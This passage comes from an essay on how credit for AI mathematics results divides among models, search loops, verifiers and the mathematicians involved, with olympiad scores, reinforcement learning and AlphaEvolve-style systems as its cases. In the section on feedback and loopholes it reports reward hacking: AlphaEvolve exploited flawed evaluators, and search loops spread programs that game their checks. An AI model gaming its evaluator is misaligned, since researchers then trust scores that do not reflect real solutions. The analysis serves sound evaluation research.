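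RedNote achieved its flawless olympiad score with a scaffold built around a branch of its model, according to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*. The system wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. This corrects Chen (2026), who credits the result to the model in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. RedNote released a different version of the model in August, without that scaffold, and the promised technical report had not appeared by 17 August. Huawei's entry was also a system built for the contest. It turned problems into a formal representation and could use software for algebra and geometry, according to Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, an article on a Chinese technology site. Both results are impressive, but they are weak evidence of what either company's model could do alone.

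Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 is much more informative about the model, although Anthropic ran it after the contest and not as an official entry. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded the first solution to each problem, as Anthropic had decided in advance, and gave all six full marks. A model with an average success rate of 80% would get all 24 right less than 1% of the time, even if its success rate varied between problems. The only selection that could have inflated the score was that attempts that ran out of tokens got another try with less reasoning effort. One of the 24 solutions came from such a retry.

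A single attempt was also much larger than a year earlier. Claude Opus 5 could produce up to 256,000 tokens per solution, nearly eight times Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit for reasoning. That leaves room for several failed approaches and a good deal of checking, work that Huang and Yang's software had to organize from outside the model. If the model now does this work without being prompted to, it deserves the credit. But the size of an attempt is no longer fixed, so reports should also give the number of tokens.

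Nvidia's run shows how many tokens a search can use when the model is weaker. Three versions of Nemotron each answered eight different prompts 16 times, which gave 384 proofs in the first round. If the verifier accepted none, the system revised the most promising ones for up to seven more rounds. It used 5.6 million tokens to reach its first acceptable proof of problem 1 and 227 million, about 40 times as many, for problem 2. Over both sessions, the system used 2.31 billion tokens. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the others, for a total of 30, one point above the gold medal threshold.

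Moshkov and colleagues also left the search running on problem 6. After almost eight and a half hours and another 610 million tokens, it found a solution that independent mathematicians scored at four points out of seven. With a longer time limit, the same system might have scored 33, a real example of the changed rules Tao had imagined.

Comparisons with 2025 need some care. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-agent company Cline, used models to grade eight public models on the 2026 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42. Qwen 3.6 35B, a small open model, scored 16 for 23 cents, while GPT-5 had scored 16 in MathArena's test for $54. Some of that difference in cost reflects the graders and the problems. The score needed for gold was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so the contests were not equally hard. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score without a scaffold, and no public model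 came close to that in 2025.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of the improvement in language models' mathematical ability has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only helps it produce, on the first try, answers it could already have found in many tries.

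In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@*k* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original "base" models caught up, and often overtook them, when *k* was large, such as 128 or 1,024. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more efficient without extending the range of problems they could solve.

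The base model can overtake the trained one when both get more attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base model can solve 60 problems out of 100, with a 5% chance per attempt on each, and can never solve the other 40. The trained model can solve only 50, but with a 60% chance per attempt on each. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 3 problems on average and the trained model 30. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 60 and the trained model 50.

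This is plausible because reinforcement learning has no successful answer to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Nvidia trained one version of its olympiad model on 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, and left out those it had never solved. Practice on these problems might still help with harder ones, so we can't rule out that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range.

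One objection is that a high pass@*k* may include lucky guesses. Every answer in the AIME, the American school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, with another model as the judge. By that measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by reading some of the solutions themselves and including programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

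Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of tasks. On some of these, it succeeded where the base model failed in every attempt. This is good evidence that training can take a model beyond what the base model could do, though it does not show that ordinary training runs do so.

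Later evidence from the olympiad system is mixed. Moshkov and colleagues ran the standard Nemotron and the version with extra reinforcement learning separately on their 30 problems. Each version judged its own proofs, and the standard one was more lenient. After one round, the standard model had accepted proofs for 5 problems and the trained one for 7. After eight rounds, both had 23, so by this count more search had apparently made up for less training. But when the separate jury graded the best proof for every problem, the trained version led by 180 points to 162. The standard Nemotron had also been through reinforcement learning before its release, so this was not a comparison with a true base model.

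A third version learned from proofs written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the first round it produced accepted proofs for five problems that the reinforcement-trained version had missed. Doubling the reinforcement-trained version's attempts recovered only one of the five. This fits another conclusion of Yue and colleagues, that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

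The dispute depends partly on what people mean by ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nearly every model could "solve" nearly every problem. If a proof comes up once in a million attempts, it takes about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it, and then a judge has to recognize it. Raising that rate to 1% makes the proof obtainable, which is a new ability for practical purposes. A higher success rate matters less in a system such as AlphaEvolve, where checking takes little effort, and it might even do harm if the attempts become less varied.

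### What a report of a score should disclose

Nobody can divide the credit for an olympiad score between the model and its surroundings without knowing how the system produced it. A report should include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the public can use it
- the number of attempts at each problem, counting parallel attempts, retries and abandoned runs, and the number of tokens in each
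- how the system chose the proof it submitted, including who or what judged the candidates and what standard they had to meet
- the time limit and total computing, ideally with the score reached at several smaller budgets
- any tools, reference solutions, hints or rewriting of the problems
- who graded the proofs, and whether they saw all of them or only the selected ones
- the same model's average score with a single attempt and no scaffold
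- the problems and complete runs that failed

Failed attempts are the easiest to leave out of a count, and claims about research problems often omit them too. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If OpenAI tried only those ten, it spent at most $20,000 in total. If it tried 100 at that cost, the model's success rate was 10%, and each solution cost up to $20,000 once the failures are included.

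## What the verifier contributes

In an AI discovery system, a verifier can filter finished candidates, give feedback during the search, and supply the rewards a model learns from. The script that checks circle packings does the first two. In AlphaProof, Lean does all three, so the verifier has a larger claim to credit there.

### How many accepted candidates are correct

Suppose that each candidate is correct with probability *p*, and that the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. The formula for judges of written proofs then becomes simpler, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

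*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a weak model is right once in a thousand attempts, 100,000 candidates contain about 100 correct ones:

| Wrong candidates accepted (*f*) | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 | 99% |

When *p* and *f* are both small, the share depends only on their ratio. With *f* at 1%, raising *p* from 0.1% to 1% brings the share to 50%. Keeping *p* at 0.1% and making the verifier ten times as strict would do the same. The better model also saves computing, since it needs 100 attempts on average to produce a correct candidate instead of 1,000.

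If *f* is practically zero, even a model that is right once in 100,000 attempts is useful, because the results the verifier accepts are all correct and the failures only use computing time. But if *p* is zero, no verifier can help, because anything it accepts would be a mistake.

AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor to AlphaProof, shows the value of a strict filter. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), its language models edit unfinished Lean proofs, pass some intermediate steps to AlphaProof and keep promising versions in a database. The system resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If a lenient judge had accepted false proofs for 3% of the 344 Erdős problems the system failed to resolve, about ten false results would have been mixed in with the nine real ones.

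The blog post *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a basic agent, which alternated between a language model and Lean's feedback, reproduced all nine solutions. This suggests those nine didn't require the database. However, reproducing known successes doesn't show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved on its own.

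Human experts must still check proofs written in ordinary language, whereas a compiler can check formal ones, according to Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians co-wrote the AlphaProof Nexus paper. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, looks for errors and revises it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how it worked through 700 Erdős problems. Aletheia's own checks narrowed down the proofs, and human experts then judged which of the rest were correct and new. They confirmed four as autonomous solutions.

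Mathematicians can also combine checks of different strengths, as they did for AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They first compared Deep Think's formulas for the sizes of the sets with the actual sizes for several primes, an easy way to catch wrong formulas, and then turned to AlphaProof to get a Lean proof. In four dimensions, they had no exact formula to compare and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked the proof by hand.

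Even Lean's *f* is not exactly zero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, counts a solution as correct if Lean's core program accepts it without forbidden axioms. The paper notes that this assumes the core program is sound, and mentions an exploit that has since been fixed. A valid formal proof can also prove the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the problem into Lean.

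### Feedback and its loopholes

During a search, the evaluator's scores affect which candidates the model writes next. One of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The mathematicians used a continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders, so that narrowing a gap counted as progress. With a simple count of touching cylinders, a near miss would score no higher than an arrangement with wide gaps. The continuous score made the search faster and more successful. The people who designed it deserve the credit for this improvement, because it did not require a better model.

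The same mathematicians encountered a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in an evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators tested a condition at only a finite number of points. Others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.01. The function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 at all those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the test even though it is negative half the time. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. To rule out all such functions, the evaluator would have to prove that the function is never negative between the points.

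The acceptance formula understates the danger of loopholes in a search because it holds *f* fixed. If one program in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a single sample is very unlikely to do so. But once a search loop finds such a program, it stores the program for its high score and includes it in later prompts, which leads to more programs like it. A verifier that worked well on ordinary wrong answers may therefore work badly at the end of a long search. Results like the scheduling program that handled only 3 of 300 transactions are to be expected.

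Small tolerances in an evaluator can also affect how systems rank. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThetaEvolve* that OpenEvolve's circle-packing evaluator allows overlaps of up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. Shrinking all 26 radii by one millionth removes any such overlap and lowers their sum by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's best sum beats AlphaEvolve's by 0.00012, so the tolerance cannot explain that lead. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve is only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of what the tolerance could add, so that ranking is meaningful only if both systems used the same rules.

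Wang and colleagues also report typing errors in AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for another task, the third autocorrelation inequality. They corrected the errors, so their results and AlphaEvolve's are for slightly different problems.

An evaluator can work as intended and still measure only part of what people want. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used their system, TTT-Discover, to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. Its kernels beat the fastest human entries in one competition. The organizers praised them but warned that storing some numbers at lower precision, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical problems in full-scale use. The system also improved the score of a method for removing noise from genetic data. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed that result, cautioned that better scores may not lead to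 new biological insights.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

Filtering cannot make a model more likely to find a proof, but training can. AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs that it had found itself and Lean had accepted. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people have written very few formal proofs, so there was little for a model to imitate. The training worked as follows:

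1. Researchers trained a Gemini model to translate mathematical problems from English into Lean, and applied it to about a million problems.
2. The translations yielded some 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), or about 80 for each original problem.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible steps in Lean. A language model proposed the steps, while a second network, modeled on Google DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, helped to guide the search.
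4. Training on the proofs that Lean accepted made the language model better at finding further proofs, including harder ones.

The translations did not have to be perfect. A mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as reliably. Learning from a verifier meant that nobody had to write model solutions or mark millions of attempts. Lean made practice on this scale possible, though it supplied no ideas for the proofs. The practice used as much computing as one of Google's AI chips could do in tens of thousands of days, according to Chen and Jiang.

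For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) say in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* that it generated millions of variants of a problem and learned from them. Rute (2024), in a Lean forum post, gives examples from an interview with Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Easier variants give the model successes to learn from when all its attempts at the original problem fail.

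At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

The systems worked under much easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, even though Google DeepMind had an automatic translator. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, far beyond the students' time limit. Google DeepMind also credits team members with developing separate systems for finding final answers. These matter because many olympiad problems ask for an unknown number or function, and the formal statement must include that answer before anyone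 can prove it correct.

AlphaProof's two failures, both in combinatorics, show the limit of what a verifier can do. Lean could have checked a correct proof of either problem, and the training should have made AlphaProof more likely to find one, but it found neither.

The language model in AlphaProof was small. *Formal Conjectures* tested a slightly updated version with 3 billion parameters (weights). A model that small with little practice in Lean would probably have solved none of these problems, so the training deserves a good deal of the credit. Wang and colleagues report that training on variants can improve AlphaProof's results beyond what more searching alone achieves, so some of that credit belongs to the training on variants.

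Later systems show that a strong general model can do without specialized training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) compares several on the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem contest for university students. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to use Lean, solved 11 problems, and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Numina-Lean-Agent as Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with tools for using Lean. Lean gave the agent feedback and checked its proofs, but the model was not retrained. However, Claude's developers may have used Lean in its original training, in which case the model had already learned from the verifier.

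### Systems that learn while they search

AlphaProof's training during the contest has counterparts in systems that write programs. AlphaEvolve keeps its models' weights fixed, so what it learns from the evaluator goes into its database and prompts. Three later systems also change a model's weights:

| System | What changes during a run | Weights of the model that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
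| AlphaEvolve | Stored programs and prompts | Fixed |
| ThetaEvolve | Stored programs and the solving model | Updated |
| TTT-Discover | Stored programs and the solving model | Updated |
| HarnessTTT | The best program, the scaffold and the model that writes the scaffold | Fixed |

ThetaEvolve adds reinforcement learning to a loop like AlphaEvolve's. Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 circles with a very small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The average total over three runs was 2.35 with training and 2.10 without it. The untrained runs lasted 600 rounds of 512 programs, and the trained runs were no longer. Even the best trained run reached only 2.52, less than the total for a simple grid with one extra circle in a gap. The experiment shows that training helped a weak model, but not that it led to a discovery.

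When the researchers rewarded the model only for producing edits in the right format, it did no better on the third autocorrelation inequality than it had without training, so the gains from training depended on the evaluator's scores. When they trained it but always started from the first program, it did worse than the untrained model with the full loop. A complicated final program is almost impossible to write in one attempt, so the model needed the loop's stored programs to build on in order to find improvements it could learn from.

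TTT-Discover uses a different reward, because a discovery needs only one excellent result. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward *R*. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

*J* = log E[*e*^(β*R*)],

where E stands for the average and a larger β gives more weight to the best results. Imagine one model that always earns a reward of 1 and another that earns 10 once in a hundred attempts and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.1. With β = 1, however, *J* is 1 for the first model and about 5.4 for the second, which is the one more likely to set a record.

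Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed the training and the reuse of earlier programs, separately and together. Each version wrote 25,600 programs with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the running time of each version's fastest kernel in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts reuse earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
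| With training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training saved 78 microseconds when every attempt started afresh, but 858 when attempts could build on earlier programs. Shapley values would assign 11% of the total saving to training and 89% to reuse, but neither alone was enough to beat the best human entry. The choice of reward also mattered a great deal, since training for the average reward, with reuse, reached 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than no training. These were single runs on one task, so the exact figures could easily change.

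A complete run cost about $500. The method works only where the evaluator gives a continuous score, so it cannot be used on problems where the only feedback is whether a proof is correct.

In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the solving model fixed and used the reward to train a second model, which writes the solving model's scaffold (its instructions, tools and rules for when to restart). They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for both. On the problem of packing 26 circles to maximize the sum of their radii, the solving model reached 1.48 with the initial scaffold. The sum rose to 2.37 when an untrained second model revised the scaffold, and training that model raised it to 2.636, equal to the best known result.

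Ma and colleagues also compared three uses of the same reward on two mathematical problems: training the scaffold writer, training the solver, or only giving the scaffold writer more information in its prompt. Training the scaffold writer gave the best results, and did so soonest. But each method had only 320 runs of its models, while TTT-Discover normally uses 25,600, so the test is weak evidence of how training the solver would compare in a full-sized run.

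A scaffold that writes its own tools could also write tools that exploit the evaluator. The researchers hid the evaluator's code and the correct answers, blocked internet access and tested each tool in isolation. They still treat the results on two of their 14 tasks with caution. On one of these, using a larger model raised the score from 0.74 to 0.97, when no other system had scored above 0.80.

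### When the loop has changed the model

AlphaEvolve leaves the model's weights unchanged, so researchers can switch off the loop and still have the model they started with. ThetaEvolve updates the weights during a run, so "the model alone" could mean the weights from before or after the run. Using the later weights credits the model with what it learned in the loop, while using the earlier ones credits the loop with all of that learning, although a less capable model might not have learned it.

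Wang and colleagues saved the weights of ThetaEvolve's small model partway through the best circle-packing run and used them in a new run without further training. The new run improved faster than the original had. Someone who tested the importance of training by switching it off at that point would find little loss, even though training had produced the improvement. The saved model also did better than the original model on problems it had not trained on, sometimes matching models trained directly on those problems. It had apparently learned something general about improving programs.

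In HarnessTTT, a trained model writes the scaffold, so crediting the scaffold means partly crediting a model. The scaffold can also be used apart from both that model and the original solving model. When Ma and colleagues gave the scaffolds to five other solving models, average scores rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points on a normalized scale, although they ran only one search with each model.

One workable convention is to separate the model from the loop at the moment the system receives the problem. Whatever the weights contained before then counts as the model, and any later change counts as part of the loop. By this rule, AlphaProof's weeks of training before the olympiad belong to the model, while its training on variants of the contest problems belongs to the loop. The rule is easy to apply to TTT-Discover, which stores what it learns in a small set of additional weights that researchers can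 remove.

The rule requires knowing which problems the model already attempted in training. In 2024 Rute questioned whether another system, DeepSeek-Prover, had been tested on problems also used in its reinforcement learning. If so, it would have attempted each one many times before the official count began, and pass@*k* would greatly understate the number of attempts behind each success.

The convention is also somewhat arbitrary. Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so even the "original" weights are partly the product of earlier loops and verifiers.

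### Kambhampati's case for external verifiers

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that a language model should get credit for suggesting ideas but not for reasoning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) bases this argument on tests of planning. In a test that involved rearranging blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems when given one example, but only 26 after the objects and actions were renamed. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning software, so the researchers concluded that the model was mostly retrieving plans similar to ones it had seen.

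In a test on coloring graphs so that connected points have different colors, GPT-4 did worse when asked to criticize its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended with a wrong one. It was no better at verifying answers than at producing them.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, which pairs the model with external verifiers that send back criticism until a plan passes. The verifiers guarantee that accepted plans are correct (*f* = 0 in the acceptance formula), but the system can only find a solution if the model suggests it (*p* > 0). Kambhampati's essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that further training would not prove that a model can plan, since it only turns planning into retrieval from memory.

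LLM-Modulo describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof well, but the claim that models cannot reason or check their work has held up poorly. In 2025 an OpenAI model wrote gold-medal proofs in ordinary language, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts, and Claude Opus 5 later got all 24 of its olympiad attempts right without a scaffold. If a model gets nearly every proof right the first time, an external verifier cannot be the reason the proofs are right.

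The gains from Huang and Yang's procedure suggest that self-checking now works much better too. The 2024 paper said there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism unless developers trained models on corrections as well as correct answers, and developers now do something close to that. *MaxProof* describes how the developers of the model M3 worked on its ability to verify and refine proofs, then used those abilities in a search. M3 passed the human gold-medal threshold on both the 2025 international olympiad and the 2026 American one.

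Kambhampati and colleagues also argued, independently of test results, that a model cannot be reasoning in a principled way because it spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit by using more tokens on harder problems. They anticipated this objection and answered that step-by-step prompts or training change the original task. That answer may have been reasonable when people had to supply the steps, but it is less convincing now that models produce long chains of reasoning by themselves.

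The claim that training only produces retrieval is harder to settle. ThetaEvolve's saved model improved on problems it had not trained on, so it cannot simply have memorized answers. But it might have memorized useful habits, such as which optimization routines to try, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell such habits from reasoning.

Kambhampati is still right that guarantees of correctness come from the verifier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that when OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it supplied Lean proofs for all ten. Readers could then trust the results without trusting the model. As models improve, a verifier matters less for finding results, but it remains valuable to anyone who has to rely on those results. If a model is right 99% of the time, 10,000 of its results contain about 100 mistakes, and a verifier that accepts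 only 1% of wrong answers would let through about one.

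## What people contribute: choosing, stating and steering the problem

A verifier can check only the conditions someone gives it. People usually set those conditions, and they also guide the search and interpret the results. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI agents, ranks ways of working by how much the agent does alone. Even at the most autonomous level, a person provides the research idea, the goals and the measures of success, and occasionally corrects the agent's course.

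### Seven human inputs in one discovery

Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, give an unusually full account of what people did in a discovery with AlphaEvolve. They study permutations, which are ways of ordering *n* objects. One permutation lies below another in the "Bruhat order" if a series of swaps leads from the first to the second and each swap increases the number of pairs that are out of order. For two such permutations, a number called the *d*-invariant roughly measures the complexity of everything that lies between them. The mathematicians wanted pairs with the largest possible *d*-invariant, and contributed to the search in seven ways:

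1. **Choosing the problem.** There are (*n*!)² pairs of permutations, or about 13 trillion for *n* = 10, so nobody can try them all. But a computer can calculate the *d*-invariant of any one pair quickly and reliably, which suits an evolutionary search.
2. **Turning it into a score.** Each program had to produce a pair for every *n* from 10 to 50. Its score was the average *d*-invariant.
3. **Writing the first program.** In early runs with FunSearch, the starting program left the objects in their original order in both permutations.
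4. **Giving hints.** The prompt for AlphaEvolve gave the best known values, 2*n* − 4 for even *n* and 2*n* − 5 for odd *n*, and advised looking for a general construction instead of relying on search. It also included encouragement ("I believe in you!!!").
5. **Changing course.** FunSearch only roughly matched the known values, so the mathematicians moved to AlphaEvolve. After several hours its results were still only slightly better. They left it running overnight, and the large improvement came then.
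6. **Interpreting the output.** The winning program was long, and much of its code did nothing. The mathematicians worked out that when *n* is a power of 2, it followed a simple rule: write each position in binary and reverse the digits.
7. **Proving the general case.** They proved that for *n* = 2ᵐ this rule gives a *d*-invariant of *m*·2ᵐ⁻¹, and that the permutations in between form a hypercube, a cube in *m*·2ᵐ⁻¹ dimensions.

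For *n* = 32 the new value is 80, compared with 60 for the mathematicians' construction. For *n* = 8 both constructions give 12, and the mathematicians had already found the same pair of permutations without noticing the binary pattern. AlphaEvolve's program extended the pattern to larger sizes, which is a real contribution even though reversing binary digits is a well-known operation.

Human input can also hold a search back, as the choice of score evidently did here. Some earlier programs in the run had already used the binary rule, but they did badly when *n* was not a power of 2. Only two of the 41 sizes tested, 16 and 32, are powers of 2, so these programs scored poorly and the winning program did not descend from them. The mathematicians knew that the largest possible *d*-invariant never falls as *n* grows, so they could have scored each size by the best value found at that size or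 any smaller one. That would have rewarded the binary rule as soon as it appeared.

Jordan Ellenberg says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the group had asked for something else and had not expected a gigantic hypercube. The group's paper makes the discovery sound less accidental, since the mathematicians already suspected that large *d*-invariants were related to large hypercubes. Without that suspicion, they might have recorded a better number without investigating further.

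The author list omits Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, whom Ellenberg had asked to run AlphaEvolve on the problem. Wagner made "essential contributions" but, according to the acknowledgements, could not be a coauthor for technical reasons.

In other projects, people spend most of their effort steering the model. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether one of Yurii Nesterov's optimization methods always converges. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but some of the steps before each error were correct and useful. Ryu checked the steps, kept the good ones and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. In AlphaEvolve, an evaluator and a database do this checking and storing. Ryu therefore deserves credit for choosing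 the problem and for the work that the verifier and search loop would do in an automated system.

The choice of problem also affects how to read a success rate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, it improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. But the mathematicians had mostly picked problems that they could restate as finding an object with a good numerical score, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would perform across mathematics in general.

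### Kakeya and Nikodym sets

Two families of problems from that project, on Kakeya sets and Nikodym sets, show how the division of work can change from case to case. In both, the goal is to find the smallest set of the required kind in a grid with *q* points along each side. A Kakeya set must contain a line in every direction, and a Nikodym set must contain, for each point of the grid, all the other points on some line through that point.

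| Problem | Who found the construction | Who first analyzed its size | Who checked or proved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakeya, 3 dimensions | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | AlphaProof, in Lean, for one construction |
| Kakeya, 4 dimensions | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | People, by hand |
| Kakeya, 5 dimensions | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | People, by hand |
| Nikodym, 2 dimensions | AlphaEvolve, after a hint about the possible size | Deep Think | Tao, in a new written proof |
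| Nikodym, 3 or more dimensions | Tao, starting from AlphaEvolve's idea | Deep Think, for the earlier version | Tao |

People made several choices that affected every row. They chose generalizer mode and decided when to pass a construction to Deep Think. They also showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small cases, because they had found that less data led to more general programs.

In the Kakeya problems, AlphaEvolve and Deep Think did most of the work after that, but the improvements were small. The four-dimensional construction was fairly similar to the published one, even in the part of the grid where the two differed. The two largest terms in the formula for its size matched those in the published bound, so any gain was in the smaller terms. The five-dimensional result was similar. Earlier researchers had not focused on the smaller terms, so there may have been easy improvements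 left to find. In four dimensions, though, Deep Think found an unexpected connection with elliptic curves that explained the form of the error term.

#### A hint about the answer's size

Work on the two-dimensional Nikodym problem came close to a controlled test of how much a hint helps. For grids where *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew that sets of about *q*² − *q*^(3/2) points exist. When they didn't tell AlphaEvolve this, it found only sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. They then repeated the experiment, telling it that the better bound was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually found several constructions that matched the known bound.

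The difference is large. Ignoring constant factors, *q*^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000 when *q* = 101² = 10,201. The hint gave a target but no method, and people knew the target because someone had already solved the problem. Nobody could have given the same hint with confidence on an open question. The paper describes only one experiment with the hint and one without, so luck may have affected the results.

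The resulting construction was not new either. Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it is a special case of a known one (Tao, 2025, *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*).

#### From AlphaEvolve's surfaces to Tao's theorem

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed removing eight surfaces, each with about *q*² points, from the whole grid. This suggested a Nikodym set of about *q*³ − 8*q*² points. Deep Think generalized the idea to more surfaces, with an argument that its output described as only heuristic.

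The argument can be put simply for a grid of *d* dimensions. Suppose that a typical line misses any one of the removed surfaces with probability δ. It then misses all *k* of them with probability δᵏ. About *q*^(*d*−1) lines pass through each point, so at least one should survive as long as *q*^(*d*−1)δᵏ is well above 1. This allows the removal of up to about

*k* = (*d* − 1) log *q* / log(1/δ)

surfaces. Deep Think used δ = 1/e, which is roughly right for complicated surfaces and gives *k* = 2 log *q* in three dimensions. The mathematicians then made three advances:

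- They noticed that removing points at random would do equally well and was easy to prove rigorously. Deep Think also managed to reconstruct most of that proof.
- They saw that quadratic surfaces, which are simpler, have δ = 1/2, the highest possible value. This would increase *k* by 44%, to about 2.89 log *q*.
- When neither they nor Deep Think could make the quadratic version rigorous, Tao changed the construction, putting some random points back and repairing the few places where it failed. He proved that a Nikodym set can leave out about 2.44*q*² log *q* points.

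Deep Think contributed to the last step by finding that the simple argument fails at points on a quadratic surface, because a line through such a point usually meets the surface a second time. Tao writes that the changes that got around this did not come from any AI tool and that the final proof is entirely human, but he also calls the computer-assisted exploration "instrumental" in finding it. Both statements are fair, since AlphaEvolve supplied the idea of removing algebraic surfaces, but its own version, with a fixed number of surfaces, was far weaker than the theorem.

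### Expert users and quick setups

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took only up to a few hours on average, and that the system "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in that particular problem. Much of the difference came from advice in the prompt, because AlphaEvolve tended to get as much as it could out of whatever approach the user suggested.

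The two findings are compatible because hours of setup are a poor measure of human input. An expert can type a useful hint in a minute after spending years learning why it is useful. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of their results in a few months, but that the four of them got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. They were still professional mathematicians, though, including Terence Tao, and two of them worked at Google DeepMind. They also got better at writing prompts as they went along.

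The evidence for the expert advantage is informal. The paper does not report how many users it compared or how far apart their scores were, and the experts may have chosen better problems or persisted for longer. The advantage may also depend on the search method, since in circle packing, expert hints helped ShinkaEvolve but lowered the scores of both simpler baselines. Expertise matters most when experts change the problem, as with the restated uncertainty inequality.

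### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

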